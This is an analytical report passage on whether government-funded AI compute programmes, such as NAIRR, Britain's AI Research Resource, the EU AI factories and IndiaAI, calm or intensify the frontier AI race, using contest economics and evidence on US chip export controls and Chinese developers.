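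According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), a summary of the research, the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, and Brown saw no sign that Woods's rivals were intimidated or took more risks. Both findings fit the idea that golfers try less hard when they have little hope of winning.

In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) repeated the analysis with nearly the same tournaments, then added about 40 more. The table shows how many more strokes golfers in the world's top 20 took when Woods played, with 95% margins of error.

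| Analysis | First round | Whole tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's original | 0.60 ± 0.55 | 1.36 ± 1.42 |
| Repeat with similar tournaments | 0.87 ± 0.70 | 1.17 ± 2.08 |
| Repeat with more tournaments | 0.68 ± 0.69 | 1.09 ± 2.01 |

Brown's margins of error allow for streaks in a golfer's form. Babington and colleagues' margins also allow for conditions that all golfers at a tournament share, such as the positions of the holes. With this stricter method and the extra tournaments, they could no longer rule out that Woods had no effect. But the estimates changed little, and they are also compatible with an effect as large as Brown's. The evidence for discouragement in golf is weaker than it first seemed, but the new analysis doesn't show that discouragement is absent.

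The result also depends heavily on adjusting for differences such as course difficulty. Without any adjustment, top-20 golfers scored six strokes worse when Woods was playing, partly because he chose tournaments on harder courses.

Babington and colleagues mention another challenge. The economists Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo found that golfers did no worse when the tour's nearly random pairing put them in the same group as Woods. This is good evidence against intimidation but weak evidence against discouragement, because Woods reduced the chances of everyone in the tournament, including players in other groups.

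### Other sports

Babington and colleagues looked for the same effect around the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. They found no reliable effect on any of these stars' closest rivals. In women's golf, top players took 0.6 fewer strokes over a tournament when Sörenstam played, but the margin of error was 1.8 strokes either way. Weaker skiers were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish the men's downhill when Maier was racing. They may have skied more cautiously or learned from watching better skiers in the practice runs.

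Some studies find that a star's presence improves rivals' performance. Drugov and Ryvkin list such findings for sprinting, other track and field events, and swimming, alongside findings of worse performance in golf and chess. One possible reason is that runners and swimmers compete side by side and may spur each other to go faster. Babington and colleagues left those sports out of their analysis because rivals might affect each other's performance directly. AI developers can observe each other only partly, since they see released models but little of the work that leads to them.

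These studies involve experienced professionals and large prizes. But they measure performance during a contest, whereas an AI developer decides years ahead how many data centres to build. A golf tournament also pays about half of its roughly 144 entrants. The winner gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%, so a golfer who can't beat Tiger Woods still has a good reason to try. If second place in AI is also profitable, a dominant leader will discourage its rivals less than winner-take-all models predict.

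### Programmers with more and stronger rivals

TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, provides better evidence because it assigned contestants to groups at random. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) analysed 755 contests between 2005 and 2007 involving 2,775 programmers. In each contest, 15 to 20 people in a virtual room had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The top two won an average of $110 each, and a good result also improved a contestant's public skill rating, which employers such as Google and Microsoft used.

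The platform divided programmers into rooms of at most 20. The size of a room depended mostly on how many people were left over, so it was close to random. When the number in a room rose from 17 to 19, the weakest programmers scored about the same, those in the middle scored lower and the very best scored higher. More than 95% of the observations were of programmers below the skill level at which scores began to rise with room size.

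Boudreau and colleagues had predicted this pattern. The weakest programmers have almost no chance of winning, with or without an extra rival. Those in the middle already face many close rivals, so another one makes their effort less worthwhile. The strongest expect to gain enough from competing to justify working harder to stay ahead.

The theory is less clear about which group frontier AI developers belong to. In a contest with one prize and five contestants who each know only their own ability, adding a sixth reduces effort most for a contestant who is better than 80% of the potential field. Only those near the very top work harder. If that holds for AI, a new entrant backed by public compute might spur the leader while the developers just behind it try less hard. But the leading AI developers know a good deal about each other's strength, so this result may not apply to them.

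Stronger opponents can also discourage programmers. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* compares programmers just above and just below the skill rating that separates TopCoder's two divisions. The two groups are about equally good, but those above the line face much stronger opponents. Among 1,677 programmers in 38 matches, performance was 20% lower on average against the stronger opponents. Experienced programmers reacted more than newcomers, which is a reason to doubt that discouragement is only a beginner's mistake. Fonseca's laboratory players also responded more to inequality as they learned the game.

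Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found in *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type* that adding competitors on the same platform often reduced each contestant's effort but also widened the search for solutions. How much each effect mattered depended on the kind of problem. More AI developers could therefore advance capability faster by trying more methods, even if each put in less effort.

### Reserving prizes for weaker contestants

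Cotton, Hickman and Price (2016), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, tested a policy that helps weaker contestants. They ran a mathematics contest for 992 pupils at ten schools in Utah. The pupils took a practice test, had ten days to study on a website if they chose, and then took the real 25-question test. The top 30% won between $4 and $34.

Cotton and colleagues chose at random whether pupils in one school year competed against pupils a year older or only against their own year. In the second case, each year had its own equal share of the prizes, so the younger pupils no longer had to beat the older ones. The table gives averages adjusted for school and practice score.

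| Pupils | Contest | Used the website | Minutes of practice | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Both years together | 7% | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Younger | Own year only | 16% | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Older | Both years together | 10% | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Older | Own year only | 14% | 5.1 | 8.5 |

The younger pupils practised almost three times as long when they had their own prizes, and their scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The best of them tried a little less hard, as theory predicts, because they could now win with less effort. The older pupils' practice time and average score did not change significantly. Total effort therefore rose, as the discouragement effect implies. However, only 118 of the 992 pupils ever used the website, so the practice figures depend on few people.

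A larger policy change had a similar result. In *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied what happened when universities in Texas could again consider race in admissions. Average scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, rose for both white and minority pupils, and the gap between them narrowed. University places matter far more to pupils than $34 does. However, the policy was not assigned at random, so other changes in the same years could have contributed.

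In the Utah contest, helping the younger pupils posed little threat to the older ones, because the two groups no longer competed with each other. The closest equivalent in AI would be a government contract reserved for smaller developers. Public compute instead helps a trailing developer compete for the same prize as the leader, and the contest provides little evidence of how a leader would respond to that.

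### Level firms and laggards in industry

Competition between firms over technology is closer to the AI race. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) model an industry of two firms that improve their technology one step at a time. The firm that is a step ahead can produce more cheaply, so it takes the market and earns a profit, while its rival earns nothing. When the firms are level, they undercut each other and earn little, unless they collude to keep prices up.

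A firm level with its rival therefore has a lot to gain from getting ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call escaping competition. A laggard has less to gain, because catching up only puts it in a price war with an equal. More intense competition makes level firms innovate more and laggards innovate less, so its overall effect depends on how much of the time firms are level. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. When competition is weak, firms are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation. When it is already fierce, one firm is usually ahead, so more competition mainly discourages the laggard and slows innovation.

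The model also includes help for the laggard, which can sometimes copy the leader's technology for free. The next table shows the effect of this help when a leader earns 0.5 a year, level firms earn nothing, and a firm that averages n steps a year through its own research pays n²/2.

| | No free copying | Free copying 0.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steps a year by each level firm | 1.00 | 0.74 |
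| Steps a year by a laggard's own research | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 17% | 27% |
| Average research spending by both firms | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Steps a year by the best technology | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Free copying reduces private research spending, the first measure of racing, by about 30%, because a lead doesn't last as long and a firm that is behind can wait for help. But the best technology advances about 15% faster, because firms compete hardest when they are level, and free copying keeps them level more often.

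A single unexpected intervention that closes the gap has a different effect. Without free copying, the two firms together spend 0.09 a year while one is ahead and 1.00 while they are level, so the intervention raises spending almost twelvefold until one pulls ahead again. The effect of help depends on whether the firms expect it, as in the two-win race worked out earlier.

These results are a limited guide to AI because copying a technology is more like reading a rival's published research than receiving chips. The model also assumes that a firm can never be more than one step ahead, so the leader does no research, whereas leading AI developers do.

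### What the British data show

Aghion and colleagues compared the model with data on 311 firms listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by the industry's average profit margin, with a smaller margin meaning more competition. Patenting was highest at a margin of about 5%. Their estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than the same industry at about 5%.

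Innovation could itself change profit margins, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations, the European single market and rulings against monopolies. They still found an upside-down U relationship between competition and innovation.

Aghion and colleagues measured how far each firm's productivity was below that of the best firm in its industry. Industries with smaller gaps patented more at every level of competition, and their patenting responded more strongly to changes in competition. This is the finding that matters most for public compute, and it agrees with the prediction that evenly matched rivals race harder.

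The study is weaker evidence about what would happen if a government closed a gap between firms. The policy changes altered competition, not the distance between firms, and industries with small gaps may differ from others in ways that also affect patenting. Patents also measure what research produces rather than what firms spend on it. Research spending showed the same upside-down U, but the estimates were not statistically significant. British firms did not have to report this spending before 1990, so most firms' figures are missing before then.

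The paper prompted much research, which Griffith and Van Reenen review in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Data on American firms show a related pattern, in which innovation rises and then falls as a firm's sales grow relative to its industry rivals'. But later models that reproduce this pattern can also produce other relationships between competition and innovation, depending on the numbers put into them, so the upside-down U may not hold everywhere.

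### Disk drives, where laggards innovated more

Makers of computer disk drives competed for decades to store more data in the same space. The firm with the densest drive could take customers from the others until a rival overtook it. In 1997 the economist Josh Lerner found that firms behind the leader tended to innovate more than the leader. Later work covering the industry's whole history also found that each year's leader was less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind it. Firms further behind also survived longer than one would expect in a winner-take-all race.

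This conflicts with Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader makes the greater effort, but is consistent with Aghion and colleagues' model, in which laggards do all the research whenever there is a gap. It doesn't show that laggards spent more. Matching a density that a rival has already reached may be easier than setting a new record, so a laggard could improve more often for the same money.

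Leaders may also hold back because a new product takes sales from their old one. Igami (2013) studied this effect among disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms were slower than new entrants to adopt new technology, even though they had a substantial cost advantage and a strong motive to get in first. Igami estimated that the threat to their existing products explains at least 51% of the delay.

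An AI developer also loses sales of its old model when it releases a better one, but leading developers may have less reason to hold back than the established disk drive makers did. They can run either model on the same chips, and they may lose their customers anyway if a rival releases something better first.

Of these cases, the disk drive industry is the most like frontier AI, with a few large firms, high stakes and successive generations of products. It suggests that a developer just behind the leader will try hard even if the two aren't equal. If that developer is short of chips, public compute would let it act on a motive it already has.

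## Records of existing public compute programmes

Public compute can change the race directly only if serious competitors are allowed to use it and get enough to make a difference. The American and British programmes mostly serve people who aren't trying to build frontier models. Europe's planned gigafactories and India's subsidised chips are more open to companies that might compete, but no government yet offers a developer anything near the compute the leading developers have.

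### The American research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines resources owned by many organisations. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The partners donate computing time, data, AI models and expertise, which American researchers and educators can access through a central website. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI among the partners.

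The pilot connected just over 400 research teams and educators with these resources in its first 18 months. Bruch puts the figure at about 900 after two and a half years, so the rate of new connections nearly doubled over the following year. Some of these users may have received a classroom tool or a dataset rather than compute, and the totals don't measure how much compute a typical team got.

The NSF rules for the $35 million operations centre bar it from buying or running the hardware that researchers use, doing its own research, and holding competitions to choose new resources. The NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five. The private partners keep some influence over who benefits, because their technical staff help allocate what they donate.

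NAIRR gives free compute to people who are not competing in the race, so it has no direct effect on it. OpenAI's participation fits this reading, since a company is unlikely to donate to people it sees as rivals. OpenAI may also hope to hire the recipients or sell to them later.

NAIRR could still affect the race indirectly. Ashley Atkins, the operations centre's deputy director, told Bruch that the research NAIRR supports leads to start-ups and products, though any effect on the frontier would probably take years to show up.

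### Britain's AI Research Resource

The first stage of the British programme had £250 million in funding and centred on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI is by far the larger, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, while Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). Another government page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists a machine called Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn.

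Isambard-AI has about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates the smallest of the five frontier developers had at the end of 2025. It fell from 11th in the world ranking of supercomputers in November 2025 to 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These positions overstate how the two machines compare with others worldwide, because the ranking includes only computers whose owners submit results, and AI companies seldom do.

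Access is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms. The guidance describes three ways to get access. The table compares the free hours with what the smallest frontier developer could compute with its 600,000 H100-equivalents.

| Route | Intended for | Free chip-hours | Equivalent in chips running nonstop | Time the smallest frontier developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
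| Gateway | First-time users and tests of new code | Up to 10,000 in three months | 5 | 1 minute |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 in three months | 9 | 2 minutes |
| Innovator | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000 in six months | 11 to 34 | 5 to 15 minutes |

The last Innovator deadline was in January 2026, though the government plans routes for bigger projects. Firms on the Rapid Access route can use the chips only to develop products before launch, not to serve customers. All access must also comply with British subsidy law, which is meant to limit distortion of competition. That would make it awkward for ministers to give one company enough compute to challenge the leading AI developers.

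Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Running nonstop, the machine would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, so the average project got at most 48,000, the equivalent of five or six chips running all year. The projects include work on dementia, air pollution, lameness in dairy cows, and language models for Welsh and Cornish. Applied research like the dairy project does not compete with OpenAI to build advanced AI.

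Some of the start-ups might be closer to the race. In the podcast Node to Node, Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, describes start-ups with time on the machine as "racing ahead doing things that they just couldn't have done otherwise". He has an interest in saying so, because the machine's creators want money for a bigger one. Also, a start-up that builds its product on a frontier company's model is that company's customer, so helping the start-up increases the rewards of leading at the frontier instead of adding a competitor there.

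Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a minister's answer that the government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030, covering both the twentyfold expansion of the resource and a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Twenty times the original two machines would be about 130,000 chips, roughly a fifth of what the smallest frontier developer had at the end of 2025. That developer will presumably have far more by 2030. The expanded resource would be enough to train a serious model, but only if the government gave most of it to one project, and so far the government has spread its compute over hundreds.

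Britain seems to have a more modest goal than matching the frontier. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) describes it as home-grown AI that businesses such as banks could fall back on if they lost access to American models. The White House had briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's advanced models that June. Such a fallback could even calm the race slightly. In the basic model, private spending is proportional to the prize, so if a cheap domestic substitute took 5% of the leaders' expected profits, they would spend 5% less competing for the rest.

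### What the British evaluation measured

The government paid the consultancy London Economics about £265,000 to evaluate the programme. According to the contract notice (Contracts Finder, 2025), the evaluation will test whether the programme improved public access to compute and whether this led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI, but the listed objectives don't include any effect on private spending on the race.

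The government published the evaluation in November 2026. London Economics judged the early programme a clear success, according to Salmon, and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government projects. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. A large majority of the users surveyed said the benefits were worth the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said the access had led to innovations or new products or services.

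The two-fifths figure is the closest any of these programmes has come to measuring an effect, but it is weak evidence of causation. People who have received something free and useful tend to speak well of it, and they can't know what they would have done without it. Some might have rented chips from a cloud company, in which case public compute replaced private spending, as a free allotment does in the basic model. A good test would compare applicants who narrowly got time on Isambard-AI with those who narrowly missed it. There should be enough of both, because every call for access in its first year attracted more demand than the machine could meet.

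The evaluation found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it covered, which included the set-up and the first phase of operation. But it warned that demand was beginning to strain capacity as the programme gave more computing time to start-ups through Sovereign AI, the government-backed venture fund. The Bristol centre is also preparing an inference service, described in University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, that would let a wide range of users run finished AI models on the machine. Both this service and a shift from universities towards start-ups would bring the programme a little closer to the race.

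A companion report estimates that Britain's AI compute investments return £6 for every £1 of public money. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the return on the country's general research supercomputer at £8.30. These estimates depend heavily on how the analysts value research, so the difference may mean little. They also don't show whether public compute calms or intensifies the race. If it helped a British company release stronger models sooner, an economist would normally count that as a gain, but someone worried about the total effort going into AI capabilities would consider it a harm.

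Salmon also describes a survey-based study by another consultancy, Technopolis, which found that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced compute. This figure can't refer to the volume of computing, because the same study estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most about 57 million, or less than 0.2%. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use the national machines. The demand estimate is also hard to believe as a measure of what British users run today, because it equals around four million H100s running nonstop, more than twice OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

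### Europe and India let companies in

The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that give free computing time to researchers, start-ups and small firms. By October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body had chosen 19 centres. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, or around 4% of what the smallest frontier developer had. The factories resemble the British programme on a larger scale, as both support researchers and firms that might one day compete.

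The five gigafactories that the Commission first proposed would together come close to the smallest frontier developer's total compute. The public fund would cover a third of their capital costs. Even if the owners passed all of that on to users, prices would fall by less than a third, because they must also cover electricity and staff.

India cuts the price of compute more directly. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission pays up to 40% of the compute bills of eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 it had assembled about 38,000 processors of various kinds from private suppliers.

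In the basic model, giving such discounts to a laggard in the race would raise both private spending and total compute. With unit costs of 1 for the leader and 3 for the laggard, private spending is 0.375 and total compute is 0.25. Cutting the laggard's cost by a third raises these to 0.44 and 0.33, and a 40% cut raises them to 0.46 and 0.36. In Europe, a possible recipient is Mistral, which Olson describes as France's attempt, "with mixed results", to rival OpenAI.

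India's subsidy is more likely to affect entry. In the earlier example of five equal incumbents, a newcomer stays out if its costs are at least 25% above theirs. A 40% subsidy would let it enter even if its unsubsidised costs were about twice theirs. But a newcomer whose subsidised costs were still 20% above the incumbents' would want about a sixth as much compute as each of them. The five frontier developers averaged about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the newcomer would want about 200,000, five times India's whole pool.

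India has been willing to concentrate its compute. In 2025 it chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model and gave it use of 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, 120 times the largest allotment on Britain's standard routes. The smallest frontier developer could do that much computing in 30 hours.

### The programmes beside one company

Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company rents most of its compute, so this is a better measure than spending on buildings and equipment alone.

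| Programme | Public money | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much | Form of access | Place in the contest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 8 hours | Coordinates free allotments | Non-contestants |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | Under 3 days | Free allotment | Mostly non-contestants, a few possible entrants |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | 12 days | Price cut of up to 40% | Possible entrants |
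| All British public compute to 2030 | Up to £2 billion | 25 days | Free allotment | Mostly non-contestants, a few possible entrants |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | About 7 months | Subsidised construction | Laggards and possible entrants |

The sums aren't strictly comparable. The public money is spread over several years, the Indian budget covers more than chips, and the American award excludes donated resources. Even after adjusting for these differences, only the gigafactories would come near the scale of a single frontier company.

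Public compute could weaken the race by making further spending less decisive, but a rough calculation shows that this would take far more than Britain plans to build. If one developer's costs are three times another's, closing that gap increases private spending, and decisiveness has to fall by a quarter to cancel the increase. If equally matched developers receive free compute and prices stay constant, decisiveness falls by the share of their compute that is free. The five frontier developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A quarter of that is about 1.5 million, or 280 machines the size of Isambard-AI. At Isambard-AI's price per chip, they would cost about £63 billion, some thirty times Britain's planned spending on public compute to 2030. If Britain instead built its twentyfold expansion and gave all of it to those five companies, decisiveness would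 fall by only about 2%.

Adding one competitor to the race takes much less compute than weakening competition across the whole race. A government that gave 100,000 chips to a capable company could plausibly create another competitor, and contest theory suggests that this would usually raise the total effort put into capabilities. So as public programmes grow and open up to companies, they are likely to be large enough to intensify the race long before they could calm it.

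### Leadership as a stated aim

American officials have changed how they present NAIRR. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) presented it as a way to widen the range of people who do AI research and to open up work on auditing, bias and AI safety. By September 2025, the NSF was opening its description of the programme with the need to maintain "unchallenged U.S. leadership in AI" and calling NAIRR a partnership for innovation and national competitiveness. The NSF still included interpretability, security and trust in its list of goals, but placed them last.

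British officials use similar language. In its guidance, the government ties the AI Research Resource to its growth agenda and promises that the twentyfold expansion will give Britain "the power to become an AI leader". But Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents the country's approach as accepting that it can't compete with big technology companies on cash and compute.

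These aims matter for the race even where the machines are small. If another government takes the talk of leadership seriously and expands its own programme in response, public compute becomes part of a race between states. The programmes' user counts and satisfaction surveys could not show this. Any evidence would be in the timing of rival governments' budgets.

The safety work is easier to justify. The University of Bristol lists research on the safety and security of future AI systems among Isambard-AI's first-year uses. This research needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a machine too small to affect private spending could still reduce disaster risk. To find out whether it does, an evaluator would have to trace which results frontier developers adopted.

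### Who sells the chips

One criticism of public compute is that governments that want to reduce a few companies' control over AI end up buying from those companies or their suppliers. The official partners in the British programme include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE. Researchers who learn on one supplier's chips or cloud service may also find it hard to switch later. The concern is greatest where the supplier is a frontier developer or finances one, because it could then spend some of the public money on the race.

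The amounts are too small for this to matter much at present. The criticism also does not fully fit the United States, where NAIRR's private partners donate their resources instead of selling them, though they still gain new users and a say in how the programme runs.

The British government is using its own demand to give new AI hardware suppliers an early customer, which could weaken the established chip makers over time. In December 2026 it awarded £146.8 million in contracts to three developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will go into the AI Research Resource, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms*. That is about two-thirds of what Isambard-AI cost.

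If the policy works, though, AI chips will become cheaper for everybody, including frontier developers. In the basic model, a general fall in the price of compute doesn't change private spending but raises total capability effort.

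## Observed changes in access to AI chips

No government has given frontier developers equal access to compute. Since 2022, the United States has instead tried on a large scale to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. If unequal access discourages rivals, Chinese developers should have cut their effort and American developers should have eased off.

### From the first controls to the remote-access rule

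In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department changed its performance limits to cover those too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, lists the rules that followed. The broadest was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

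The government has also changed direction on individual chips. In April 2025 it banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. It let those sales resume that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

Chinese companies found ways around the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, gives the example of a criminal case in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. At the price per chip of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, $3 billion would buy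 about 55,000 chips, or 9% of what the smallest of the five frontier developers had at the end of 2025.

Renting chips abroad was easier, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, of buying servers with banned Blackwell chips and using more of them in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

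The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), then issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to close the remote route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, counted across linked data centres, is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly a thousandth of the smallest frontier developer's compute. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

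### Chinese developers kept trying

In the basic contest model, a laggard spends a quarter less when its costs are three times the leader's than when they are equal. Some developers might drop out.

Chinese developers showed little sign of giving up. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models that were among the country's most advanced. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the same trend almost a year later.

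The table suggests what the developers did instead, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability score, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
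| Qwen3, July version | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

The Chinese models in the table improved by about six points during 2025 with hardly any more training compute. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, but the comparison favors R1 because it reasons at length before answering and this version of Grok 3 does not. Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are a fairer comparison because both are reasoning models, and they were released within two weeks of each other. They used almost the same compute, and Qwen3 scored about six points higher. However, the margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away.

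DeepSeek's papers suggest that Chinese developers' training compute stayed flat because they were short of chips, rather than because they were discouraged. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, describes training on 2,048 H800s, one of the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. Connections between H800s are slower than between H100s, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to move data between chips while the chips were calculating. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute, and says the company plans to use more.

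DeepSeek therefore resembles the earlier example of a laggard short of money, where free compute added to the race instead of replacing purchases.

### Copying, domestic chips and open release

Some of the apparent efficiency came from American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which saves the developer much of the cost of learning to produce such answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Anthropic describes such copying as a main reason Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. It has an obvious interest in making this claim, but it also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese laboratories from investing in their own data. In the economic model by Aghion and colleagues, such free copying reduces private research spending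 but speeds up progress in the best technology.

Chinese-made chips have helped much less. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China can't yet make advanced memory chips at scale or buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Cairo Review expected pressure on Chinese developers to ease as domestic supply grew. But in November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* still described them as dependent on the methods that Washington and American companies were trying to block.

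Chinese developers also released many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. This helps companies that are short of chips, because customers can supply the computing power themselves. A free model that is nearly as good as the best may also calm the race slightly by reducing the profit from winning, as a British fallback model might. But open release may not last. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models to themselves, and in Epoch AI's data the Chinese model with the most training compute, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, is available only as a service.

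### What the new rule may do

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That forecast of "a year or longer" doesn't show whether Moonshot would also be discouraged into spending less, because it fits both cases. Suppose each release needs a fixed amount of compute, and the rule raises Moonshot's costs from three times the leader's to six times. If Moonshot kept its spending constant, it could buy half as much compute, and a release would take 12 months. If it cut its spending by 35%, as the basic model predicts, a release would take about 18 months.

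Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' source says this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could delay the model until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. Z.AI must have started work on GLM-5.4 before the rule, but the release is consistent with a developer responding to scarce compute by using less of it per model.

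### How far behind they are

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

Other measures suggest that American and Chinese models perform almost equally well. Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily put the gap at about 3%.

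Measures of the gap in score and in time conflict less than they seem to. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's scale and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, a difference of 5%. The frontier was rising by 14 points a year, so this 7-point gap put DeepSeek about six months behind. The gap also varies by task. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a hacking score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

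In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that timing adds noise to the measured gap between the two countries' models, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Fitting smooth trends to each country's models reduces the noise, but a record-low gap in any one month may still mean only that a Chinese company has just released a model and an American one is about to.

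### Whether American developers sped up

If closer rivals compete harder, American developers should have sped up as Chinese developers narrowed the gap. Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced steadily at 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The faster pace began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have caused it. The trend also shows no jump after R1's release.

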